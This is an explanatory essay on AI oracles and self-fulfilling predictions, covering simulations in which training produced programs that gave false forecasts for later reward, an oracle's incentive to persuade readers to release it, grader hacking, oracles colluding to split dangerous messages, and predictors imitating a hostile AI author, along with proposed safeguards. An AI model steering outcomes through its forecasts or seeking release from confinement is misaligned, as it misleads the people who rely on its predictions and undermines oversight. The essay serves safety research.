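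Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, makes a similar point less formally. Yudkowsky worries that systems trained to predict people will look for ways to make prediction easier. According to a summary of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope replies that predicting is something these systems do, not something they want to do. He compares them to people, who evolved eyes but don't explicitly aim to see well in the long term.

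Pope's reply applies to a model trained on a fixed set of past data, but other kinds of training reward influence. Reinforcement learning commonly tries out different answers and strengthens those that receive the most reward. If the crowdfunding predictor learned this way from live campaigns, announcements near 0 and 1 would receive more reward than announcements near 0.5, so training would strengthen them even if nobody intended it.

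Hudson lists four ways in which the incentive could arise even if developers never deliberately train a model on the effects of its predictions.

- The model might search, comparing several possible forecasts and choosing the one with the best expected score. Developers could build in the search, or the model could learn it.
- Some selection process other than ordinary training could favour steering. Clients who hire the forecaster with the best record, for example, would reward one whose record was good because its forecasts changed events.
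- A model trained only on historical data might generalise badly. Nothing in its training distinguishes "match the outcome" from "get a good score", since the two coincide when the outcome is already fixed. They come apart after deployment, if the model recognises that people will react to it.
- Developers might build powerful models by some method that does not use gradient-based updates at all.

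The last of these has no stated mechanism, so it is more a warning about unknown methods than an argument. The third is the hardest to rule out by inspecting the training process, because the process would look harmless. Demski had already turned these worries into a story about a prediction machine in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (October 2019), which linked oracles to the possibility that training produces a model with its own internal optimisation.

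The second pathway has the best experimental support. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a learning system will discover that it can raise its score by changing its own future data. In their simplest test, a program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the right prediction for both was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other less variable in the next round, which reduced later errors. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost always predicted correctly instead of exploiting this effect.

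The researchers then added population-based training, a standard method that trains many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although the measure of success stayed the same, many programs now learned to make the false prediction, because those that did faced easier problems later and were more likely to be copied. Larger populations and more frequent copying made this more common.

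A second test used a game in which a program could give up some reward now to make its next round more rewarding. The researchers told the programs to consider only the present round, but population-based training again produced programs that gave up present reward for later gains. Even without any copying, Q-learning, an ordinary form of reinforcement learning, produced the same behavior in three of five runs because the program had picked up a correlation between its current action and its previous one. Telling a system to ignore future rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that it will ignore them.

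Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that recommends articles. Reading about a topic increased a user's interest in it, and users who disliked the recommendations visited less often. The recommender became accurate faster with population-based training than with ordinary training, but its users' interests also drifted faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, and less drift below that. This fits the idea that a system must be fairly good at prediction before it can benefit from steering users.

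These simulations are small, and the researchers built the opportunity for influence into each one. The simulations show that changing the training method can make programs act on an incentive that previously didn't affect their behavior. The researchers tried to prevent this by rotating programs among parallel copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own influence. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

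### Has anyone seen a forecaster do this?

Forecasts commonly affect what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that this happens whenever a model predicts something about people, and that firms with enough influence can use predictive models to steer populations towards more profitable outcomes. Such a firm has chosen profit as its goal, whereas an oracle could steer events because predictable ones earn better scores. Apparently nobody has documented an oracle doing this in actual use. The demonstrations so far come from simulations like Krueger's and the toy environment in which Hudson trained models.

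*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in the United States, Britain and India that measured how interacting with a language model changed people's beliefs and behaviour on public policy, finance and health. The results are evidence about how much influence a model can have, but the experiments didn't test whether rewarding accurate forecasts would lead a model to use that influence.

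Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to forecast. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on prediction-market questions and news headlines, and it matched or beat the accuracy of leading models of the time. Training on recorded questions like these gives a model no chance to increase its reward by steering events, since its answers cannot change results already in the data.

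Live training removes that protection. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) cites FutureWorld, a 2026 reinforcement learning environment that rewards predictive agents based on real-world outcomes as they occur. Even in live training, a forecast can affect the result only if someone sees it and reacts. The risk arises when a predictor learns from its scores while people act on its forecasts, which becomes more likely as people come to rely on AI forecasts.

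The lack of observed cases of manipulation is only weak evidence of safety, because a predictor that successfully steers outcomes looks much like a skilled one. In the crowdfunding example, a predictor that always announces success has an average loss of 0.10, while an honest one has 0.25, so a client who compared their records would hire the manipulative one.

A calibration check would catch that predictor. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. These campaigns would succeed only 90% of the time after forecasts of 100%. But the check would not catch a predictor that chose between two forecasts, either of which would come true if published. If newspapers printed a 90% chance of a run for many banks like the one in the example, about 90% of those banks would suffer runs, and the forecasts would look excellent. Perdomo notes that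 someone who saw only such data might conclude that the predictor had no influence.

To detect this kind of steering, an investigator would have to estimate f, for instance by showing different forecasts to comparable groups and comparing the outcomes. This would be feasible for crowdfunding campaigns, but few people would agree to such an experiment with bank runs.

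## Can the question be framed to remove the incentive?

The crowdfunding predictor gains from a false forecast because backers read the forecast before the campaign ends, and the campaign's result determines the predictor's score. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two oracle designs to deal with this influence. Their counterfactual oracle earns a score only for answers that nobody reads. Their low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a short list of answers, none of which its designers consider dangerous.

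Both designs pessimistically assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, after which it would collect the highest possible reward. If developers always switched the oracle off before anyone read its answer, it would gain nothing from persuading people, but it would also earn nothing for accuracy and so have no reason to answer accurately.

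### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle gets around this with a random draw. For the crowdfunding campaign, one episode would go as follows.

1. A user asks how likely the campaign is to reach its goal, and the oracle stores its answer where nobody can see it.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of erasure might be 5%.
3. If the device doesn't erase the answer, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does the user read the forecast.
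4. If the device does erase it, nobody ever reads the forecast. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the campaign to end and scores the copy with a proper scoring rule.

Let o be the oracle's answer, F the outcome and E the erasure. The expected reward is then

P(E) × 𝔼[S(F, o) | E],

where S is the scoring rule. The answer can affect the campaign only through its readers, and after an erasure it has none. The outcome in the scored episodes is therefore independent of o, which is the condition that the proof of honesty needs. The oracle does best by reporting 𝔼(F | E), the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer. A message that talked a reader into releasing the oracle would earn nothing, since the reward for that episode is already fixed at zero when the reader sees it.

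Suppose the campaign has a 30% chance of success if backers see no forecast. The table compares the expected Brier loss when every forecast is public with the loss in an erased episode.

| Announced p | Loss if public and scored | Loss in an erased episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 0.3 | 0.226 | 0.210 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.700 |

The two extreme false announcements score best under public scoring, while 30% scores best under erasure. The frequency of erasures doesn't change which announcement is best, because it multiplies every number in the last column by the same amount.

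Erasure also gives a definite answer where no public forecast could be right, as with the town council that builds its barrier whenever the forecast is above 10%. If that council wouldn't build without a forecast, a counterfactual oracle reports a 40% chance of a flood. The council then builds the barrier, and the chance falls to 5%. The 40% is wrong as a prediction once the council acts on it, but it correctly warned the council of the risk without a barrier.

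Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the difference with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When the forecast was public, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted. A company on course for 6 would earn 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error went to zero in those episodes but not in public ones. Under the experiment's formula, a company's public profit would be 30% higher than the forecast even if the network were perfectly trained. For the company on course for 6, a public forecast would have to be 10.5 to come true, and the training does not reward the network for finding that number.

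The experiment shows what the answers mean, but it is a weak test of safety because a network trained this way would not have tried to steer anyone anyway.

### Erasure as a way of choosing training data

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) points out that, in machine-learning terms, "erasure" just means that the current episode has become a training example. A model trained on old records already has no chance to influence the outcomes it learns from. Erasure extends that protection to live events, so the oracle can keep learning as the world changes.

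The oracle's answer must not affect how the correct answer, or label, is produced, although people may look at the question. The training episodes must also be chosen at random after the oracle has answered, so that it cannot predict which answers will be used for training and behave well only on those. Dai takes this second condition from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who described the same idea in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*.

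Dai at first thought that this ruled out cheating on the score, provided that a secure system only compared the stored answer with the label. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that the grading system is a physical object, and that making it very hard to hack runs into the same problems as building a very secure box. Dai then distinguished a model that tries to be close to the true label from one that tries to make the grading system report a small error. The two behave identically in every training episode without hacking, so training cannot select for one over the other.

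Dai then noticed that even the first model could reduce its error by changing the label, if it escaped its box. Developers need a model that minimises its error while treating the label as beyond its influence, whether or not that is true. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and was unsure how to make training produce one. Erasure therefore removes the reward for influencing readers but doesn't determine what a trained model will pursue. Dai thought Armstrong and O'Rourke's conclusion that their designs were "both safe and useful" was misleading.

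### What erasure costs

The oracle learns nothing from the answers people read. At an erasure rate of 5%, it takes about 10,000 questions to collect 500 scored answers. Each erased episode also has to produce a result that the automatic system can measure. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, for example, they have to test it after an erasure without seeing the oracle's prediction. Otherwise the oracle has no incentive to get that question right.

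Users also have to accept the loss of an erased answer. If they respond by putting the same question to a second oracle, the first one's best forecast will describe a world in which people act on the second one's answer, so an oracle's answer will again influence the outcome being forecast. A council whose answer is erased in February must therefore decide about its barrier without a forecast that a machine has already computed, and it will be most tempted to break this rule when the decision matters most.

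A close parallel arises in medicine, where hospitals use risk scores to decide whom to treat. Successful treatment makes high-risk patients look as if they had been low-risk, so a new score fitted to their records will underestimate their risk. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose caring for a group of patients without the score and using their data to update it. A larger group gives a better score but leaves more people without its benefit. The paper gives methods for finding the best group size and applies them to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

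*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that withholding scores must not expose patients to an unacceptable risk of harm, but notes that the alternatives are never updating the score or updating it from distorted data. Where hospitals don't record which treatments a score led to, a held-out group may be the only workable way to update it. An oracle's owners would face the same choice, and I expect few would welcome it when the predictions are about floods or epidemics.

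The answer also describes a world the reader is not in. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering prizes for good questions to ask such oracles, Armstrong conceded that it "might not even mean anything real to us". In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), he argued that it is still easier to interpret than a self-confirming forecast, which could lie anywhere unless we understand the world very well, because "had we not seen this, that is what would have happened" has no feedback loop. He also suggested asking for the forecast both with and without the assumption of erasure, and using the gap to gauge how manipulative an answer could be. For the crowdfunding campaign, the two figures would be 30% and 50%.

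Erasing one oracle's answer leaves other oracles' answers in place. If several firms run stock-market oracles with separate random draws, each oracle learns from prices that the others' published forecasts have moved. A commenter on Dai's post worried that the oracles could learn manipulative forecasts from one another this way. Hudson and colleagues conclude in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that counterfactual oracles can be much safer, but that this depends on the exact counterfactual, how the model represents it internally and what other oracles are doing. The versions that developers have some idea how to build are less safe than some they don't know how to build.

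### Choosing from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle needs no erasures. Its designers draw up a list of permitted answers, for instance the companies on a stock exchange, and ask which share will do best over the next week. The oracle names one. People read the answer and may trade on it. At the end of the week the oracle receives

R = (n − r)/(n − 1),

where n is the number of companies and r is the rank of the one it named. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The episode then ends, and the oracle must have no stake in later ones. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over a series of harmless-looking answers.

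Restricting the oracle to a list of answers protects people from a message that would free it, because no such message is on the list. The oracle can still be rewarded for influencing the outcome, though. If investors rush to buy whichever share it names, it can earn the maximum reward by naming almost any share. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. Deciding whether a question qualifies requires some knowledge of how people will react, which the user often lacks.

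The design can handle some questions whose answers can't be checked automatically. Suppose a funder wants to know which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. The funder can pay for the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then base the reward on how much better the oracle's choice turned out, which may be an entirely subjective judgement. A counterfactual oracle couldn't easily work this way, since its grading has to be automatic.

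Splitting a long answer between oracles can make it unsafe. Suppose designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but the question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10. They might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. Each half is one of 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, and two oracles that both gain from a release could each supply half of a dangerous answer. The split is safe only if the designers can verify and reward the first half before they run the second oracle.

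### When the answer is a text

Many of the questions people would want to ask a very capable oracle need longer answers than a number or a choice from a list. They might ask it to predict the report that a team of engineers will publish next year on the town's flood defences. A counterfactual oracle can do this because its design doesn't limit the length of an answer. After an erasure, the engineers write their report unaided and the automatic system compares the two texts. If there is no erasure, the town receives in an afternoon a report that would have taken the engineers a year to write.

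The difficulty is that the oracle predicts whatever text will appear, whoever writes it. One remaining problem on Dai's list is that a hostile AI might take control of the oracle's reward in the future being predicted, which would give the oracle a reason to produce answers that help that AI. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version of the problem that can arise without any control over the oracle's reward. It treats a language model as predicting the text that its data collection would pick up. The model takes the text in a prompt as given and infers what most likely produced it. Users can specify what the document looks like but not the facts behind it, so a page headed "report by the town's engineers" doesn't establish that engineers wrote it.

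Asking a predictive model for better work makes it more likely to predict what an AI author would write. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, ended a short article on the future of AI by attributing the piece to "an AI writer", although later stages of the model's training may have made it more likely to name an AI.

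Suppose the oracle assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists and would supply the requested text, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that people could write anything as good in the time available. If the oracle then assumes that the text exists, the hostile AI is ten times as likely as people to have written it, so the oracle would answer with its best guess at what such an AI would write. That would be a problem even if the oracle were not superintelligent, just as it would be unwise to take advice from a person doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence.

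Hubinger and colleagues go through many remedies and find limits to each.

- Users could ask about a world in which a disaster has held back AI, such as a nuclear war that some researchers survive. But an AI that already exists could fake the evidence of a disaster, so no such assumption can push the probability of an AI author below the chance that one exists today.
- Developers could remove all AI-written text from the training data. A hostile AI could still get people to write what it wanted.
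- Users could split a long project into many short ones, each modest enough for people to have done. If each run has an independent 1% chance of imitating a hostile AI, they should expect to meet one in about a hundred runs.
- They could accept only proofs that a computer can check. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues thought that almost none of the outputs people might want could be verified in this way.

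They observe that without a remedy, the method is safe only if the world was going to be safe anyway, because the chance that the predicted author is a hostile AI depends on how likely such AIs are to exist. As a fallback, they suggest asking only for work that some group of people could plausibly have done. An oracle can predict such work fairly safely, but if asked for anything beyond that, it will almost certainly predict the work of an AI.

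An oracle that assumes its answer was erased must also infer why nobody read it. If people simply ignored a powerful predictor, that would suggest something was wrong, but a random draw provides an innocent explanation. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that people commit in advance to obeying a true random number generator, which a hostile AI could not manipulate, though the oracle may still assign some probability to tampering with the device. Erasing answers more often lowers that probability. With the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a hostile AI, and assuming that it would always fake an erasure, the probability that a hostile AI is behind a given erasure is about 2% if one answer in 20 is erased at random, but 91% if only one in 10,000 is.

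Even if an oracle's answer is actually erased, it can still affect the outcome if another AI guesses what it was and people read the guess. Hubinger and colleagues therefore doubt that ignoring one oracle's output is enough, and are somewhat more hopeful about asking about worlds with no powerful AI.

### Reporting every forecast that could come true

Heitzig rejects the counterfactual question for a simpler reason. The person asking knows from the start that "assuming I never learn this answer" will be false once they read the answer. If the outcome depends on what they believe, the forecast describes a different situation from the one they are in. People consult an oracle to be influenced by its answers, so Heitzig accepts that influence and tries only to stop the oracle from choosing among forecasts that would each come true if given.

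Heitzig's example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announced 10%, 80% or 90%, that figure would prove accurate, although 80% is unstable: a slightly lower figure would start a decline towards 10%, and a slightly higher one would start a rise towards 90%. Without a forecast, the chance is 40%. By picking any single number, the oracle would be making a decision about the founder's future, so Heitzig has it report a set of numbers.

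A natural first requirement is that announcing the set should lead to a probability inside it. This is too weak. The set containing only 10% qualifies, and so does the set containing only 90%, so the oracle could still choose between them. The whole range from 0 to 100% also qualifies and is useless. Heitzig therefore takes account of readers who narrow the answer down. Let f(C) be the probability of success after the oracle announces the set C. The set is strongly self-consistent if

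C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

In words, if a reader adopts and acts on any part C′ of the answer C, the resulting probability is in C, and every number in C results from a reader adopting and acting on some part of it. The empty set counts as a part and represents no answer, so C always includes the 40% baseline.

Several sets may satisfy this equation. The oracle reports the smallest, called the least fixed point, which is contained in all the others. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that it exists, because enlarging a set can only add to the possible reactions. When the forecast has no influence, the least fixed point contains only the ordinary single probability.

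The set can be built step by step, starting empty. In Heitzig's model of the startup, the probability is 40% if the oracle says nothing, so 40% goes in first. Announcing 40% would lead to 31%, so 31% is added too. The oracle can now say nothing, announce 40%, announce 31% or announce both, which lead to 40%, 31%, 23% and 27% respectively. Repeating the step fills in every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. The set never reaches 80% or 90%, because the 40% baseline is below the precarious value.

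Heitzig suggests two refinements. One is to allow only intervals as forecasts. He proves that the smallest interval then runs from the no-forecast baseline to the self-fulfilling value reached by starting at the baseline and repeatedly announcing the resulting probability. The theorem assumes that a higher forecast never lowers the real probability, that small changes in the forecast don't cause jumps, and that a range never provokes a reaction outside the span of reactions to the individual numbers in it. For the crowdfunding campaign, the interval would be 30% to 50%, with the counterfactual oracle's answer at one end and the self-fulfilling forecast at the other. The founder in Heitzig's model is unsettled by vague answers, which breaks the last assumption, but working through her case still gives an interval of 10% to 40%.

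The other, even-handed way is to start from the baseline together with each single number that would come true. For the startup, this gives a range of 10% to 90%. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better, so the oracle's builder has to choose. The choice matters a good deal to the founder, but the builder at least makes it openly and in advance.

### What can anyone do with "10% to 90%"?

Suppose an investor can put 1 million euros into the startup and get 3 million back if it succeeds. The investment breaks even at a one-third chance of success. At 10% it loses 700,000 euros on average, and at 90% it gains 1.7 million, so the even-handed answer of 10% to 90% doesn't settle whether to invest. Neither does the narrower range of 10% to 40%. An investor who always plans for the worst will stay out, and if everyone acts on the 10% figure, the startup's chance will be 10%. In Heitzig's model,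 announcing the full range leaves the startup with a 41% chance, almost exactly the same as announcing nothing.

Unlike a single forecast, the range does show that success depends largely on what people expect. A founder who learns this could bring her investors together and try to get them all to commit. People would then choose between the good and bad self-fulfilling outcomes, as the oracle proposal always intended, though the choice may fall to those with the largest audience.

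Wide ranges are easier to use for safety checks. Suppose a developer will release an AI's output only if the chance of harm is below 5%. If the reported range is 1% to 3%, the developer can release the output, and if it is 20% to 40%, the developer withholds it. A range of 1% to 40% is a reason to defer the decision to a person. Heitzig suggests judging by the upper end of the range in such cases. He offers the method to the Scientist AI project. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes the project's design, which already has a separate layer that decides which predictions to release.

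Nobody has yet built such an oracle, and the hardest part may be estimating f. The calculation requires the reaction to every answer the oracle might have given, but an outcome can be observed only for the answer it gives. Heitzig lists this among his open questions.

For the town council with the 10% threshold, the smallest strongly self-consistent answer is the pair "5% or 40%". Silence or an announcement of 5% leads to a 40% chance of a flood, and an announcement of 40% leads to a 5% chance. Both numbers are correct, but the council can use them only if it knows that 5% is the risk with the barrier and 40% is the risk if it does nothing. A conditional forecast would have included that information.

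## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in outcomes?

Training a counterfactual oracle doesn't reward it for influencing its readers, but Wei Dai pointed out that training might still produce a model that tries to. The main current attempt to deal with this is the Scientist AI, a predictor meant to have no stake in what happens after it answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposed it as an alternative to general-purpose AI agents. A few months later, Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

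The motive for training such a predictor is distrust of how companies train current models. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio argues that both stages of training give models goals that nobody chose. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing their own goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever human raters approve of, which can include flattery.

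*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) uses the laws of physics as an example of prediction without preference. Gravity pulls an apple down in the same way no matter who is under the tree. Much of the earlier work on oracles tried to confine an AI that might already have goals, whereas LawZero hopes to train a predictor that never acquires them.

### Keeping facts apart from claims

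Training a model to continue text makes little distinction between an engineer's report, an advertisement and a lie. LawZero therefore proposes rewriting the training text so that every statement in it is true, a step it calls contextualization. For example, the false statement "The Sun revolves around the Earth" would become the true statement "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth." The data would present direct measurements, outputs of computations and proven statements as facts, and everything else as communication acts, which are records that a named source said something at a certain place and time.

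The predictor then has to explain why people wrote what they did. Whenever a source claims X, training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, alongside others such as a mistake or a motive to deceive. Suppose a town's flood embankment has a 50% chance of being sound. A property developer would call it sound 90% of the time if it was and 60% of the time if it wasn't, so the developer's claim that it is sound raises the probability to only 60%. An independent engineer would call it sound 90% of the time if it was and only 10% of the time if it wasn't, so the same claim from the engineer would raise the probability from 50% to 90%.

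Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, describes the aim as replacing "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?" This change also avoids the danger that a model asked for an engineers' report will guess that a hostile AI wrote it and imitate that AI, because a model asked whether the embankment is sound doesn't have to guess an author.

LawZero's published description of the rewriting step isn't detailed enough to build it from. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the formal account LawZero released in July 2026, gives requirements for the step but no finished algorithm. It is also still unclear exactly what counts as a factual statement. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as one, and the formal account lists "The Earth orbits the Sun". Both are very well established, but neither is a measurement, a computation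 or a proof. Somebody has to decide which findings are established enough to count, and the predictor will treat any finding accepted by mistake as certainly true.

Another difficulty is that most records outside mathematics and science will be communication acts, which record that someone said X without confirming it. The predictor therefore has to learn what "X is true" means in politics or business from few confirmed examples. LawZero's researchers expect it to learn this because one fact can explain many documents. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the predictor answers a question consistently when it is paraphrased or translated.

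After Bengio (2025) presented the programme in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, someone asked which part would be hardest. He named the risk that the programme's statements drift away from their ordinary meaning. He had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out. Someone else worried that attackers would plant false text in the data. Bengio replied that text of uncertain truth would count only as evidence that somebody wrote it. That helps against a planted web page, but not against an attack on the software that sorts facts from claims.

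### Aiming at the Bayesian posterior

The rewritten data give the predictor something to aim at. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible explanation of the world, and updates it on the evidence. The result is the posterior. If P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is a dataset of n records, the posterior probability of a statement y in a context x is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

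The predictor's answer, Q(y | x), is an estimate of the posterior probability that statement y is true given x. In LawZero's example, y is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 5%. Training minimises a penalty, J(Q), which is zero only if Q matches the posterior on every question.

LawZero calls a predictor honest if its answers are determined by the prior and the data, not by the effects of those answers. Such a predictor can still be wrong. If one theory puts the chance of a flood at 10%, another puts it at 50%, and the data support both equally, the predictor answers 30%. It has no drive to run an experiment that would show which theory is right.

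Calculating the posterior exactly is infeasible because it would require considering every possible explanation, so a second model, the Explainer, suggests a few relevant hypotheses. The predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages over them. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer doesn't have to be neutral, since a neutral predictor evaluates its hypotheses.

Bengio claims that, with enough data and computing power, the predictor may fail to report something it could have worked out but will rarely be confident in a false statement. This only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is to get a model to report what it has worked out internally. Because the claim describes behavior in the limit, we can't tell from it how much computing power a trustworthy forecast of next spring's floods would need.

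### Training without feedback from deployment

In consequence-invariant training, the effects of deploying a prediction never influence which predictor is selected. The dataset is fixed before training starts. Developers may not reward a predictor for what happens after people read its answers, or choose between two saved versions by comparing their errors after deployment. Bengio also rules out rewarding a predictor for the effects it predicts its answers will have.

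This would forbid the population-based training with which Krueger and colleagues produced programs that made false predictions to get easier problems later. It would still allow questions about consequences. A predictor can learn what happened after past forecasts, just as it can learn what happened after past floods, without being rewarded for causing those outcomes.

Formally, a predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when we swap the labels of any two possible futures that share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, so they don't favour either future. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proves that the posterior has this property and gives an example of what the property prevents.

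A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor announces a chance between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor with a stake in the marker being at +10 could announce 75% whenever the marker was below +10 and 25% whenever it was above. Every forecast would be accurate, so checking accuracy would not reveal that the predictor was steering the marker.

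Left and right are symmetric in this example, so an invariant predictor that gives 75% at +5 must give 25% at −5. The predictor that steers the marker towards +10 gives 75% in both places, so it isn't invariant. But a predictor that pulls the marker towards 0 from both sides is invariant, because 0 is its own mirror image. How much protection invariance provides depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which LawZero's researchers haven't analysed. Because a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors, they require only that training treats predictors that are mirror images of each other alike, and they admit that this is difficult to test from outside.

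LawZero promises "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" in its announcement of the work, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). That is too strong, because the predictor can't learn from its mistakes in use until developers retrain it on a new dataset that includes the results. Versions that influence outcomes can also still have an advantage between training runs, if customers keep whichever version has the best record.

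### When the forecast changes the outcome

A predictor could ignore its own influence, but it would then be wrong whenever people acted on what it said. LawZero instead treats the released answer as an intervention, something that a person or program sets from outside. During training, the predictor gets questions of the form "How likely is Y if the answer you give is q?", for many values of q. In symbols, it estimates

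Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q)),

where Q̃ is the released answer and "do" means that somebody sets it to q, whatever the predictor would have said.

For the crowdfunding campaign, a good predictor would give the real chance of success after each possible announcement. It gains nothing from these announcements, because it only describes their effects. An outer program then looks for an announcement that matches the chance of success predicted to follow it, which here is 50%.

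The bank in the newspaper example has three such announcements, 10%, 60% and 90%. The outer program has to choose between them, and LawZero requires it to use explicit criteria that people can audit. Heitzig's alternative is to report a set of answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* allows the program to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of harm, which would mean printing 10% and probably saving the bank. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the most uncertain one, the newspaper would print 60%, and the bank would have a 60% chance of a run. The choice of criterion therefore affects how likely a run is, and the criterion that sounds more neutral would be worse for the depositors.

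Sometimes no announced probability matches the probability that results from announcing it. The outer program may then release the one with the smallest gap between the two. In the earlier example, the council builds its flood barrier only if the forecast is above 10%. If the program announces just above 10%, the council builds the barrier and the chance of a flood falls to 5%, a gap of about 5 percentage points. If it announces 10%, the town stays unprotected and the chance is 40%, a gap of 30 points. The program therefore announces slightly more than 10%.

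If the council's threshold were 30%, the same rule would leave the town unprotected. Announcing 30% would lead to a 40% chance of a flood, a gap of only 10 points, while announcing slightly more would get the barrier built and leave a gap of 25 points. An auditor could confirm that the program followed the explicit rule of minimising the gap, but that rule takes no account of whether the town floods.

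The method also needs accurate answers about announcements that nobody has made. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* suggests creating small, artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It isn't obvious that what the predictor learns from these situations would apply to a bank run.

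### Deciding what to release

The outer program can also withhold an answer. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing that figure, the program uses the predictor to estimate the probability that a harm on the designers' list will follow. The result is 30%, so the program withholds the answer.

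The program calculates how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of harm compared with staying silent. It measures the increase in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of harm. If that chance were 1% with no answer and 30% with one, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by about 3.7. The program withholds any answer that raises them by at least a chosen threshold, α.

The outer program's rules do take consequences into account, but people write those rules and can read them. The rules are based on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. That is reasonable for questions about toxins but not for flood warnings, and LawZero's researchers say that cases where withholding an answer is risky need separate analysis.

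### How likely is training to produce a dangerous predictor?

Training starts from a random network and involves further chance along the way, so the same procedure can produce many different predictors. The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* limits the probability of getting a dangerous one:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The designers choose a harmful event, such as people losing the ability to shut the system down. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it, with the outer program filtering its answers, would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit compared with never answering.

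The possible predictors can be sorted into narrow bands by training penalty, so that those in a band are about equally far from the posterior overall. R_shell is the largest fraction of randomly initialised predictors that are dangerous in any band. C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction in any band.

The proof is short. The dangerous fraction of each band starts at no more than R_shell and is never more than C_bad times its starting value during training, so it is always at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't be higher than that either. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were a billion instead, the limit would be 100%, so the theorem would give no useful bound.

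Nobody can calculate either number in practice. The theorem assumes that a finite C_bad exists, and the argument that both numbers are small is informal.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users would require it to miss 100 dangerous replies per user. If 1% of the predictors in a band would miss any given dangerous reply, and the errors were independent, the fraction that missed all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. LawZero's researchers give this figure only to illustrate scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

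Treating errors as independent is misleading here, because one flaw in a network can cause thousands of similar errors. If one predictor in 10,000 underestimated the danger of every emotionally manipulative reply, the dangerous fraction of predictors would be about one in 10,000. According to an appendix to the same work, the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors can vary greatly with little effect on the penalty.

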